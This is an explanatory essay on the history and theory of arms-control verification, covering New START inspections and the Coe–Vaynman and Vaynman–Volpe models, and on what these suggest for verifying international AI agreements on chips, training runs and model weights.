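# Arms-control and dual-use verification: the historical record and its lessons for AI agreements

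## What verification is and what a sending state risks

Verification in arms control means finding out whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. States have done this for more than sixty years, mostly with nuclear weapons. Much of the difficulty is present when an inspector has to count the nuclear warheads on a rival's missile without learning how they work.

American and Russian inspectors did this under New START, the now-expired 2010 treaty that limited both countries' long-range nuclear weapons. Each side could choose one missile at short notice and check its warhead count against the number the host had declared, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes. Under the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities*, the host could prepare the front of the missile out of the inspectors' sight and cover each reentry vehicle (the cone that carries a warhead back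 through the atmosphere), as long as the inspectors could still tell whether their number matched the declaration. If the host did this in an enclosed space, the inspectors could search it beforehand for other warheads and watch or seal its exits.

Sometimes a host declared that an object on the missile was not nuclear. The annex sets out a neutron-detector test for such claims. The host's escorts take two background readings at least 50 metres from the front of the missile and average them. If that average is B, the comparison number is B + 4√B, rounded up. The escorts then take two readings at a point on the object chosen by the inspectors, and the object counts as non-nuclear if the average of these readings does not exceed the comparison number. With a background of 100 counts, the comparison number is 140. Random counts scatter by roughly the square root of their average, so with a margin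 of four square roots, a non-nuclear object is very unlikely to fail. The host may shield the detector from the real warheads nearby, and the inspectors learn almost nothing about them.

A cover that hides a warhead's design could also hide an extra warhead. This problem arose under START, the 1991 treaty that preceded New START. In a 2007 statement published by the US Department of Defense, the United States recorded its understanding that Russia would allow additional measurements of the covers on its SS-25 missile, with visual checks and seals. These measures would let inspectors confirm that each cover sat as it had in an earlier demonstration.

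### From rule to response

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, uses a definition of arms control that covers agreements on the research, development, production, fielding or use of weapons. Related agreements govern *dual-use* goods, such as uranium, many industrial chemicals and advanced computer chips, which have both civilian and military uses.

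A treaty's text defines compliant behaviour and therefore what each side should watch for when verifying compliance, as Podvig and Woolf (2019) point out in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*. Many early disputes between Washington and Moscow arose from vague wording.

The parties then usually make declarations, reporting what they hold and where. A *declared site* is one that a state has reported under the agreement, and an *undeclared site* is a relevant site that it has not reported. A declaration may be incorrect, because the numbers for a declared site are wrong, or incomplete, because a whole site is missing. Recounting what is at a declared site does little to reveal an undeclared one. The usual worry at a declared site is *diversion*, which means moving declared goods or material to a forbidden use.

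*Monitoring* is the collection of information about what a party is doing. *Verification*, in the strict sense, is the judgement, based on this and other evidence, of whether the party is complying. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* places that judgement at the political level, which is right because the data are often ambiguous. Under the treaties between Washington and Moscow, each government analysed the evidence for itself, and no outside body ruled on who was right.

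The last step is responding to doubts about compliance. The two governments took these to a standing commission, where one side could explain an odd activity or agree to correct a violation. If that failed, either could withdraw. According to *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026), such disputes are easier to settle early and in private, because positions tend to harden once accusations are public.

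No sequence of this kind catches every violation, and the governments that built these regimes did not expect it to. They aimed for *timely detection*, which means finding a violation early enough for a response to limit the harm. Podvig and Woolf quote Paul Nitze, a US negotiator, who told the Senate in 1988 that a new missile treaty gave him "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not deploy a meaningful forbidden force unnoticed. Verification is *adequate* when a government accepts the remaining chance of undetected cheating. That depends on the stakes, so verification that is adequate for a large arsenal may be inadequate for a small one. Mayhew and colleagues observe that hiding a tenth of 4,000 warheads matters far less than hiding a tenth of 100, and that after complete disarmament one or two hidden warheads could have strategic consequences.

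### The tools

*National technical means* are a state's own satellites, radars and other remote sensors. A state can use them without the other side's permission, and the earliest nuclear treaties relied on them alone. They work best on things that are large or produce strong signals, such as missile silos and nuclear explosions. The parties usually promised not to obstruct them, for instance by deliberate concealment.

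In *routine inspections*, inspectors visit declared sites and compare what is there with the declaration. Some are planned, as when inspectors watch a state destroy a missile. Others come at short notice and rely on sampling. New START allowed inspectors to examine at most ten missiles a year. Suppose that one missile in twenty carried more warheads than its owner had declared. Ten random choices would include at least one such missile with a probability of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, and thirty choices over three years with a probability of about 79 per cent. A government considering cheating has to weigh those odds, but they hold only if the host cannot hide violations before the inspection. The annex therefore barred the host from removing missiles from a base, or starting work there to fit or remove warheads, from one hour after the inspectors had named it.

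*Continuous monitoring* keeps inspectors or instruments permanently at a site to count what comes out. Past treaties used it at the gates of missile factories. *Challenge inspections* check undeclared sites, where forbidden items are not supposed to be. Hosts find these the hardest to accept, because an inspector with a right to look anywhere may ask to see something secret that has nothing to do with the agreement. The usual compromise is *managed access*, which lets the host shield whatever is irrelevant to compliance, as when hosts covered warheads during New START inspections. An *information barrier* goes further by using a device that measures something secret and shows the inspector only a yes or a no.

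The value of on-site inspection is disputed. Paula DeSutter and Christopher Ford, two officials of the George W. Bush administration, complained to *Arms Control Today* that other governments had "oversold" it, since inspectors gather data only about certain places and times. The data are limited in this way, which is a reason to combine inspection with other tools. A satellite image may raise a suspicion that only a visit can settle, and both the image and the findings of the visit can be checked against a state's declaration. Cost also limits how far states can combine these tools. Mayhew and colleagues name it as the main reason Washington and Moscow replaced START with the lighter procedures of New START instead of extending it.

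### The sending state and its risk

Checking compliance with an agreement moves information across a border, and some agreements move goods as well. The *sending state* is the one the information or goods come from, and the *receiving state* is the one that obtains them.

Sending takes three forms. A state may supply goods, such as a reactor or a shipment of chemicals, on condition that the buyer uses them peacefully. It may share knowledge, as when the parties to a missile treaty exchange flight data from their test launches. Or it may open its sites to inspectors, in which case it sends whatever they see and measure there. The literature has no common term for the sending state, which is called the supplier in writing on exports, the transferring state in writing on technology, and the inspected state in writing on arms control.

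The sending state risks misuse and leakage. Misuse means that the receiving state uses the information it obtained for a harmful purpose. Leakage means that more information gets out than the sending state agreed to reveal, or that the information reaches someone else. Both can happen without spying. Mayhew and colleagues give the example of up-to-date data on missile locations, which would help a rival both check compliance with a treaty and target the missiles. In civilian nuclear plants, the secrets are mostly commercial, such as the design of an industrial process.

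The state that relies on verification runs a different risk, undetected cheating. Measures that reduce one risk often increase the other. A radiation test for warheads, for example, passes any object whose readings fall within an agreed range. The readings may reveal the warhead's design if the range is narrow, but other radioactive material can pass for a warhead if it is wide. Access that proves compliance may also expose military or commercial secrets, a problem known as the *transparency–security trade-off*. CNAS counts it among the reasons arms control is rare, and political scientists have modelled it formally.

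In a treaty with mutual inspections, every party runs both risks because each is sometimes the host and sometimes the inspector. A supplier of goods also runs both, but in its case they are linked, because it fears that the buyer will misuse the goods and depends on verification to find out. Better checking therefore lowers the supplier's risk, whereas it increases the exposure of a state that opens its sites. A state also can't take back a design that a rival has seen, while a supplier that discovers misuse can stop the next delivery of fuel.

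*Tolerable risk* is the largest expected loss from misuse or leakage that a sending state will accept in exchange for what it gains. Expected loss is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size, so a one per cent chance of exposure may be acceptable for a factory layout but not for a warhead. The gain might be a rival's restraint, a sale, or a lower chance of an accident that would hurt both sides.

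### What an AI agreement might cover

A modern AI model consists largely of its *weights*, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with access to the weights can copy them like any other file. Developers set these numbers by *training*, in which specialised chips process very large amounts of data. Running the finished model is called *inference*. Both usually happen in data centres, which may hold many thousands of chips. The computing power that the chips supply is called *compute*. Most chips that run models can also train them, so if a state says it uses its chips only for inference, others will want to check.

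Most proposals for AI agreements start with chips. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, focuses on training that needs very large numbers of chips, because verifying it looks relatively tractable. His examples include requiring an independent auditor to approve certain high-risk training runs in advance, and requiring training to stop once a model reaches a set level of cyberattack ability. MIRI's *Summary* of a longer 2024 paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart covers how to locate chips, how to show that they are not being used for large-scale training, and how to certify tests of finished models. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believes that powerful AI built under present conditions would most likely kill everyone, and it aims for a halt to development, but the same methods could serve much milder agreements.

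Rivals might also agree to send each other something useful, such as safety methods or computing time. Such agreements resemble conditional exports more than missile treaties.

| Subject of the agreement | What a checker would need to establish | What the sending state could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | No run exceeds an agreed size or lacks approval | Code, training data, training methods |
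| Chip stocks | The number and location of advanced chips | The whereabouts of sensitive data centres |
| Model weights | Only authorised holders have copies | The weights themselves |
| Safety tests | The model under test is the one in use | Knowledge of the model's abilities and weaknesses |
| Shared safety methods | The receiving state uses them for safety | Techniques that may also make a rival's models stronger |
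| Shared computing resources | The receiving state runs only permitted work | Computing power for military use |

The size of a training run is only a rough guide to what the resulting model can do, as MIRI acknowledges, and a cheat might spread one run over many small data centres. A safety test means little if the host can submit a weaker model than the one it uses. One remedy is *attestation*, a cryptographically signed statement by hardware about what it is or what it has run. Its value depends on how secure the hardware is. MIRI warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the secret key from a current chip and use it to fake the chip's location.

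### What the evidence can show

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether verification works. Formal theory shows what follows from assumptions about what states want and know, but not whether real governments fit those assumptions. Comparisons across many treaties can show which conditions tend to accompany success, but governments choose which treaties to sign. Podvig and Woolf note that some agreements between Washington and Moscow largely ratified forces that the parties would probably have built anyway. Compliance with such agreements is weak evidence that inspections work.

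The records of particular regimes show what happened under real secrecy and hostility, but they omit violations that nobody found. Baker reports no known major failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems, which leaves open the possibility of undetected ones. Controlled tests avoid this problem because the organisers know whether the object in the box is genuine. However, they take place under much easier conditions than a real inspection, and Mayhew and colleagues report that no treaty has yet used any of the systems for identifying warheads by their radiation. Expert assessments can cover AI arrangements that nobody has built, but they rest on judgement. The AI controls already in force provide direct experience, though more of export rules and company commitments than of inspections between rivals.

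## When a state can accept inspection or a transfer

Two rivals that build up their forces in step can end with the same balance of power as before and much less money. An agreement to arm less would spare both the expense, yet states seldom make one. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete because a state can prove its compliance by letting its rival inspect. They use a model to explain why a state may refuse inspection even when it would willingly keep the agreement.

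### Who moves and what they see

Two states, A and B, bargain over disputed issues that are worth 1 in each period. Only B can change the balance by arming. In each period A either offers a division of the issues or acts against B at some cost, for instance by invading, imposing sanctions or arming in response. Acting ends the game. If A makes an offer, B chooses whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept. A rejection also leads to conflict. If B accepts, it decides whether to invest in arms, which costs k per period and succeeds with probability λ. If the investment succeeds, A finds out at once, because B wants to use its new strength in bargaining, and A has to offer more from then on.

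An investment that has not yet succeeded is hidden, and A learns of it at the start of the next period with probability τ. This probability is higher if B is open, because A then has inspectors or declarations as well as its own spies and satellites. Opening up makes B a sending state, because inspectors who can see whether B is arming may also see where its defences are weak. The model therefore allows openness to improve A's prospects in a conflict and worsen B's.

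Without a deal, B arms, and A either tolerates this or fights. B also refuses inspections because what A learned from them would help it in a conflict. B isn't trying to conceal the arming, since A assumes it anyway. Refusing inspectors is therefore weak evidence that a state is hiding forbidden weapons, which matters when interpreting Iraq's obstruction of inspectors before the 2003 war.

### A deal without inspectors

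In a deal, B refrains from arming and A rewards it with better offers. If A catches B investing, both return to how they would behave without a deal. Coe and Vaynman prove that such a deal can work with B closed if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- δ is the discount factor, the present worth of a payoff of 1 in the next period.
- λ is the chance that one period's investment gives B the new arms.
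- τ is the chance that A detects an investment that has not yet succeeded.
- S is the surplus, the value the two states save between them by having a deal instead of arming or fighting.
- k is what one period's investment costs B.
- W is B's expected value from the rest of the game once it has the new arms.
- V is B's expected value if A catches it and the deal collapses.

The right side is B's temptation to cheat, which is the discounted chance of becoming stronger minus the cost of trying. The left side is B's expected punishment, which is the bracketed term multiplied by S. The bracketed term is the probability that A finds out by the next period, either because the arms appear or because monitoring reveals a failed attempt. S is the whole surplus, the most A can promise B without becoming worse off than it would be with no deal.

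Suppose δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, k = 0.2 and W − V = 6. The temptation is then −0.2 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.37. If S is 1.5, A must detect an investment with a probability of at least 0.18 per period. If S is 0.75, the minimum rises to about 0.47, because A has less to take away and must therefore do so more often.

At the lower threshold, B is exactly indifferent between cheating and complying. Even when B already receives the whole surplus, new arms would bring it 4.5 more than the deal does. A one-in-ten chance of that gain is worth about 0.43 today, which is offset by the cost of 0.20 and a 16 per cent chance of losing the surplus, worth about 0.23. Monitoring this good is still far from reliable. If B cheated in every period regardless, it would obtain its arms before A noticed nearly 40 per cent of the time. The deal holds because B has too little to gain from trying, and this requires less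 of monitoring than reliable detection in time would.

The surplus S depends on what would happen without an agreement. If A would tolerate B's arming, S is the expected cost of B's whole arms programme, which the online appendix by Coe and Vaynman gives as k/(1 − δ(1 − λ)), or about 1.38 with these numbers. If A would fight, S is the value of what the fighting would destroy. Rivals who expect a conflict to do little damage therefore need better monitoring than rivals who expect a ruinous one.

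The condition also shows which weapons are hard to limit. A state with an advanced nuclear industry could build a bomb quickly (a high λ), so other states have to watch it more closely. Low warhead limits also require closer monitoring, which the model represents as a larger W − V. Cyber weapons are harder to limit than warships of similar military value because they have no bulk and look much like civilian software.

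### A deal with inspectors

If A can't detect enough on its own, B can raise τ by opening up. Coe and Vaynman show that two conditions must hold. The first is the inequality above with the higher τ, but S and V may also change, because A might now prefer to punish B by attacking while B is still open, using what the inspectors have learned. If so, V becomes the value B would get from that conflict, and S becomes what the conflict would destroy.

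The second condition concerns the temptation that access creates for A. Write F for A's value from a conflict that starts while B is open, and V₀ for B's value when there is no deal. The condition is

1 + δF − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V₀] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The right side is the value of all the disputed issues over time, which is 20 when δ = 0.95. The left side adds up what the two states could get by breaking the deal openly. A could attack and collect F. B could send the inspectors home and then invest, paying k for a chance λ of getting the new arms and being left with V₀ if the attempt failed. The 1 appears because B can renege only after accepting the current period's offer. If these options together are worth more than all the disputed issues, no offer can keep both states in the deal.

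Rearranged, the condition says that F may exceed what A would get without a deal by at most S + k/δ − λ(W − V₀), where S is the surplus from the case without inspectors. In the example, this limit is about 1.11 if S = 1.5 and 0.36 if S = 0.75. If access gives A a military advantage above the limit, A prefers using that advantage to keeping the agreement. Nobody monitors what A does with the information, so B's only protection is that A still does better by complying.

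An open deal must therefore be transparent enough to deter B and secure enough to restrain A. More access increases transparency but reduces security, and sometimes no level of access meets both requirements. Suppose that a conflict would destroy 0.75, that A would otherwise fight, and that A on its own detects an investment with a probability of 0.2. Suppose also that access reduces B's prospects in a conflict by as much as it improves A's. If each additional 0.1 of detection gives A an advantage of 0.1, a deal works at detection levels between about 0.51 and 0.56. If each additional 0.1 gives A an advantage of 0.2, deterring B requires a level of at least 0.58, but A has reason to attack at any level above 0.38. No level then meets both requirements, and the two states go without a deal that each would have preferred.

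The minimum here is higher than the earlier 0.47 because access harms B in a second way. A state that could profit from attacking needs a larger share to stay in the deal, which leaves less of the surplus to reward B for complying.

Without this trade-off, according to Coe and Vaynman, a deal is always possible, however much B would gain by cheating, and the monitoring need not be perfect. If A sees everything, they reason, B's cheating leads to the same race that would have happened anyway, so A loses nothing by trying. That holds only if B gets no head start, which the model ensures by assuming very short periods, so speed of response matters more in practice than the theorem suggests. With the numbers above and a conflict that would destroy only 0.3, even certain detection does not make a deal possible, because B gets one full period of investment that A would have prevented by fighting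 at once.

The trade-off is more severe when other military secrets lie near what inspectors need to see. Plants that produce fissile material for bombs are few, large and slow, and they often hold few other military secrets. But a state could turn that material into a weapon quickly and on a small scale at many military bases, where the work can pass for conventional explosives testing. A ban on this work therefore needs far more intrusive inspections in far more sensitive places. The kind of state also matters, because inspectors reveal little that is new if private firms own the relevant sites and a free press already reports on the country.

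Coe and Vaynman describe some ways to ease the trade-off. Better sensors can improve detection without any access. Rivals with open societies are easier to watch from outside. An independent inspectorate that reported only whether a state complies would remove the trade-off altogether if both sides trusted it. But a state may suspect the inspectorate of favouring its rival, or fear that the rival's spies have joined the staff.

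### From inspections to transfers

A state that supplies goods or shares knowledge faces a similar choice. The inequality below is only an illustration and comes from no published model. A state should send only if

G ≥ c + q(1 − dr)L

G is what the sending state gains, c is the loss from leakage that is certain to occur, and q is the chance that the receiving state attempts misuse. L is the loss from successful misuse, d is the chance of timely detection, and r is the share of that loss that a response then prevents. The right side is the expected loss, and G determines how much risk the state can tolerate.

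Let G = 10, c = 2, L = 100 and d = 0.9. If a response can prevent nine tenths of the loss (r = 0.9), the sending state can accept a chance of attempted misuse, q, of up to about 0.42. If a response can prevent none of the loss (r = 0), the limit falls to 0.08, and better detection wouldn't raise it, because d appears only in the product dr. With r = 0.9, increasing d from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the limit from about 0.15 to 0.42.

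Reactor fuel is close to the favourable case because the supplier can stop later deliveries, though it may not get back fuel it has already sent. Transfers of knowledge are close to the unfavourable case. The sending state can protest or retaliate, but it can't make the receiving state's engineers forget a method, so detecting misuse does little to protect it. The sender must instead choose recipients with a low q or send only knowledge with a small L.

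Inspection transfers knowledge, and the host often cannot tell whether the inspectors' government used what they saw. Managed access makes sense for this reason, because it limits what inspectors can learn while the host still controls the information.

The example understates the value of detection because it holds q fixed. A receiving state that expects its rival to notice and punish misuse may never attempt it. If the prospect of discovery lowered q from 0.2 to 0.05, the expected loss with r = 0 would fall from 22 to 7, and a gain of 10 would justify sending. In Coe and Vaynman's model, all the value of detection under a deal comes from this deterrence, because B never cheats. Whether deterrence works for knowledge depends on whether the sender can withdraw something the receiver values more than the misuse, and whether it can trace the misuse to what it sent. Tracing is difficult because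 stolen or shared methods leave little evidence of where they came from.

### How far the assumptions carry

The model contains no false alarms; A may miss an investment, but it never sees one that did not happen. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would leave the results qualitatively the same and that a high rate would make deals harder to sustain, since a state that complies might be punished anyway. But even if only 2 per cent of periods produced a false alarm, a third of fully honoured deals would collapse within twenty periods if every alarm ended the deal. Real agreements guard against this with consultations, which the model leaves out. The problem is worst for dual-use activities, because the same evidence often fits both an innocent explanation and a guilty one.

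The model also lets only one side arm under the deal, whereas most of the agreements that matter are mutual. In the appendix, Coe and Vaynman let both sides arm and monitor. A deal without inspectors then requires the surplus to cover the sum of both states' temptations, each divided by that state's own chance of being detected. If both states have the temptation of 0.37 from the example and the surplus is still 1.5, each must face a detection probability of 0.47, where 0.18 was enough for B alone. The surplus may be larger when both sides save the cost of arming, and if it is 3, a probability of 0.18 is enough again. The extension is stricter for deals with inspectors, since a severe trade-off on either side is enough to rule out an agreement.

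The model sets the running cost of monitoring at zero, on the grounds that inspectors are cheap compared with arms races. This simplification is probably reasonable for explaining whether states reach a deal, but less so for explaining the deal's terms, as the lighter procedures of New START suggest.

The theory fits the historical record reasonably well. Coe and Vaynman examine Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars and the two superpowers during the Cold War, and find that governments worried about the trade-off in all three cases. The theory correctly predicts that states would limit large warships before aircraft, because outsiders could count only the warships. Two comparisons within the Cold War provide stronger evidence, because the rivals stayed the same while one condition changed. Talks on a freeze of strategic weapons failed in 1964, but similar talks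 succeeded some years later, once satellites had improved enough to check compliance. Negotiations over the INF Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their land-based intermediate-range missiles, stalled in the early 1980s and succeeded in 1987, after the United States had proposed less revealing inspections.

The arms races in these cases make up almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows that the trade-off was present where it mattered, but the figure is not the share of spending that the trade-off caused. Severity is also hard to measure, because the evidence is largely what officials said about secrecy at the time, and an official who opposes a treaty for other reasons can always say that inspections would endanger secrets.

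### Politics at home and the wish to be ahead

Many scholars see domestic politics as the real obstacle. On this view, hawks in each capital block agreements they never wanted by demanding verification so strict that the other side will refuse it. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks have this power only because the trade-off is severe. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the other side would accept them and the hawks would have no objection left.

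The reply works against hawks who would be satisfied with proof, but less well against those who oppose any treaty and use verification as a convenient argument. Coe and Vaynman's account of the INF negotiations also gives politics a larger role than their summary suggests. Memoirs and Politburo records show that the Soviet leadership decided its military opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Soviet missile plants held the same secrets as before, but the people in charge judged the danger of exposure differently. Negotiations depend on the trade-off as leaders perceive it, and domestic politics helps determine who those leaders are and whom they believe.

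A different explanation is that states don't want equality. James Cameron has argued that American beliefs about nuclear superiority affected Washington's willingness to negotiate, and John Maurer has argued that the United States favoured limits on weapons in which the Soviet Union was ahead. Coe and Vaynman answer that a government that wants superiority should still prefer an agreement that fixes its lead to an arms race that produces the same lead at greater cost. This is sound, but it assumes that the weaker state will sign away its chance of catching up if the compensation is good enough. The model makes that easy by letting A and B divide the disputed issues in any proportion. Governments find it much harder to decide how much compensation their rank or survival is worth.

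### Upheaval as an opening

Coe and Vaynman's model explains which deals are possible better than it explains when states make them. Vaynman (2026) addresses timing in *Enemies in Agreement*. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. She argues that agreements become more likely when domestic upheaval makes a rival hard to judge. New leaders, cabinet changes and public unrest all have this effect if they could plausibly alter foreign policy.

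Vaynman argues that the kind of agreement a state will accept depends on how sure it is about its rival's incentive to cheat. A state is fairly sure if it puts the chance of a strong incentive at 10 or 90 per cent, and least sure at 50. Upheaval pushes beliefs from either end towards the middle. States that trusted each other and relied on informal restraint begin to hedge by writing the arrangement down and adding light monitoring, such as regular reports. States that had no agreement because they expected cheating become willing to risk one, but only with intrusive monitoring. It is enough for them to think that their old judgement may be out of date, even if they don't believe that the rival's new leader is a reformer.

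A made-up example shows how the second of these changes works. Suppose a state gains 10 from an agreement if its rival complies and loses 15 if the rival cheats. Heavy monitoring reduces the loss from cheating to 5, but the state loses 2 in money and exposed secrets whether or not the rival cheats. At a 90 per cent chance of cheating, the expected result is −12.5 without heavy monitoring and −5.5 with it, so the state signs neither version. At 50 per cent the figures are −2.5 and +0.5, so the state signs only if the agreement includes heavy monitoring.

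The statistical evidence comes from *Enemies in Agreement* (Vaynman 2014), the dissertation that shares the book's title, which uses a data set of agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. Leadership change and public unrest were each associated with a higher likelihood of agreement after she controlled for other influences, and the effect on monitoring depended, as predicted, on the two states' earlier relations. These associations are informative but don't establish cause. Unrest, for example, may come from the same economic strain that makes arms unaffordable. Agreements are also rare while changes of government are common, so an agreement remains unlikely even after upheaval.

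The INF Treaty is a central case for both theories. Coe and Vaynman argue that less intrusive inspections and a reassessment of the risks made the deal possible. Vaynman's later account suggests that uncertainty on both sides probably helped. In September 1987, American officials were still arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate, and Soviet advisers were puzzling over Reagan's political troubles at home. The accounts are compatible, since uncertainty can lead governments to negotiate while the inspection procedures determine whether they sign.

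Upheaval also poses a risk to the sending state, because the government that receives a secret may not be the one that later decides how to use it. A state that worries about a rival's next leader can write a right of withdrawal into an agreement on missiles or fuel and use it when that leader takes power. But withdrawal can't take back designs or methods the state has already shared, so it has to include the chance of a worse successor in q before it sends anything.

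## Which technologies have been controlled

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal fails when inspection exposes too much, but the model doesn't predict which technologies have this problem. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, try to predict this from two properties of the technology. They point out that every modern arms control agreement has limited something with a civilian use. Civilian use alone therefore can't explain why states have limited warships and long-range missiles but not cyber weapons.

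### Two properties of a technology

*Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on the technology's physical features, how far military and civilian production differ, where and how each side deploys it, and how fast a civilian version could become a weapon. A battleship has guns and armour that no cargo vessel carries, whereas many military drones look like commercial ones. When distinguishability is low, a state can violate an agreement without hiding the technology, so its rival needs more monitoring.

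*Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Cheap technologies with many uses are highly integrated, so inspecting them reveals more about a country's military and economy. An inspector looking for armed drones in a civilian factory might also learn how the firm builds its power systems, where other military drones are weak, and which factories could switch to making weapons in a war. Nuclear plants are usually separate from other industry and from most military forces, so their inspectors learn little about either.

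### Twenty-four technologies

Vaynman and Volpe tried to cover every weapon, weapons vehicle and delivery system that states have used since the industrial revolution. From existing lists of technologies and every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010, they identified 24 technologies. They used a codebook to score each one high or low on both properties. Five technologies changed enough to count twice, which makes 29 episodes. They then searched the agreements and the records of failed talks for signs that detection or exposure had been an obstacle.

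| Distinguishability | Integration | Episodes | Examples | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 2 | Long-range missiles after 1970 | Agreements with a wide choice of monitoring |
| Low | Low | 6 | Production of nuclear material | Intrusive inspection, or a narrow ban |
| High | High | 16 | Warships, combat aircraft | National technical means, or tightly limited inspection |
| Low | High | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006 | Almost no agreements |

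Long-range rockets became easier to control. When the superpowers discussed a missile freeze in 1964, the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force. The United States wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the agreement, while Vaynman and Volpe credit the growing difference between missiles and space rockets. Both changes happened within a few years, so their effects can't be separated using this case alone.

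Space technology moved in the opposite direction. Early satellites had few uses, and American analysts could tell a scientific satellite from a bomb in orbit. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and ordinary military forces and businesses depended on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans could not find a way to prove it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that inspections could reveal too much.

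The same governments signed missile treaties in June 1979 and 1987, so hostility alone does not explain the failures. However, the Reagan administration was developing its own anti-satellite missile, and verification may have been a convenient objection.

Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology is not closely integrated with the wider economy or the armed forces. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. States kept enrichment legal and let inspectors check what the plants were doing. In 1967, West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal civilian nuclear technology, but they raised no concern about their armed forces, so any loss from admitting inspectors would have been largely confined to one industry.

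With conventional weapons, governments mostly worried about what inspections would expose. In eight of the sixteen episodes they relied on their own intelligence, as the naval powers did under the warship treaties of 1922 and 1930. In others they limited where inspectors could go or how long they could stay. The Korean armistice, for example, confined inspectors to named ports of entry.

### Cases that fit badly

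Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone". States signed the Biological Weapons Convention even though it falls in this zone. Vaynman and Volpe count the treaty as support for their theory because it has no effective verification. They also treat the failed missile freeze of 1964 as consistent with the theory, although the freeze belongs to a group in which they expect agreement to be possible. The theory is hard to refute because it predicts the difficulties negotiators will face better than it predicts whether they will succeed.

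The evidence from five episodes is neutral. States had little interest in limiting early firearms or hypersonic vehicles, and the controls on airships, railcars and torpedoes were terms that victors imposed on defeated countries.

Vaynman and Volpe describe chemical and biological weapons as having a narrow military role and closely related civilian technologies throughout the economy. Yet they score modern biotechnology high on integration and chemical technology low because of its military role. If they had based both scores on civilian use, chemical technology would have fallen in the dead zone, and the inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention would be a serious counterexample to their theory. The different scores may be justified, but they show that one judgement can determine whether a case counts against the theory.

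Access does not always solve the detection problem either. After the First World War, the Allies inspected German industry, where many of the roughly 7,000 factories could make both military and commercial goods. Vaynman and Volpe describe in their appendix how one firm made artillery under cover of railway work. Inspectors had to keep returning without warning. Germany had no power to refuse them, but rivals negotiating as equals would be unlikely to accept such inspections.

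### Counting inspection clauses

The Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University has built a database of arms control agreements since 1817, described in its *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*. In April 2026 about 60 professionals, early-career researchers and students spent two days analysing it for lessons about AI, according to the Centre's *Programme* (2026) for a later conference. The resulting papers are short, came out of a research sprint, and deserve less weight than a study like Vaynman and Volpe's. Even their basic counts differ. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, finds 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, while *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, counts 99 in 31 treaties.

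Treaties between two states differ most clearly from larger ones in who inspects. Of 61 mechanisms in two-state treaties, 58 have the parties inspect each other. In treaties with more members, an international body inspects in 47 per cent of cases. Andersson Sundén and colleagues reason that hundreds of states can't easily organise mutual inspections, and that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. Such bodies also use cameras, seals and other remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. But only treaties between two states have clauses that protect national technical means from interference.

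Only 13 of the 99 mechanisms involve a challenge, and international bodies carry out nine of those. These figures count treaty provisions, so they do not show how often anyone has issued a challenge. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that states have tended not to challenge violators with powerful protectors. They therefore propose AI inspections that start automatically when continuous monitoring of electricity, chip exports and cloud services finds an anomaly in the use of computing power.

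This would spare states the political consequences of an accusation, but a false alarm would still expose the host's secrets. Andersson Sundén and colleagues acknowledge that the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. They also warn that inspection rules would need constant revision and that AI companies pay several times what an inspectorate can offer.

Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, score the intensity of verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100. They combine six measures:

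- the number of compliance mechanisms
- the depth of inspectors' access
- whether inspections start automatically
- how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover
- the independence of the inspectors
- provisions on national technical means

They give the first two the most weight. START scores 58.7, New START 56.8 and the INF Treaty 53.7. Agreements on high-risk weapons score on average 14 points higher than those on low-risk weapons, but there are many exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention, which provides for no routine inspections, scores 18.8, slightly more than the 17.4 for the Antarctic Treaty, which lets its members inspect any station at any time. The scores are therefore too rough to support fine distinctions.

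Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores mainly to politics, since Washington and Moscow had equal reason and power to demand checks. A partial alternative explanation for START and New START is technological, because long-range missiles have few other uses. The INF Treaty fits Vaynman and Volpe's account less well, since they class its shorter-range missiles as highly integrated. They answer that the parties limited the exposure from inspections by ending them after a set period. Wan and colleagues expect AI agreements to rely on reports and on checks triggered by specific events, with less access than the missile treaties gave.

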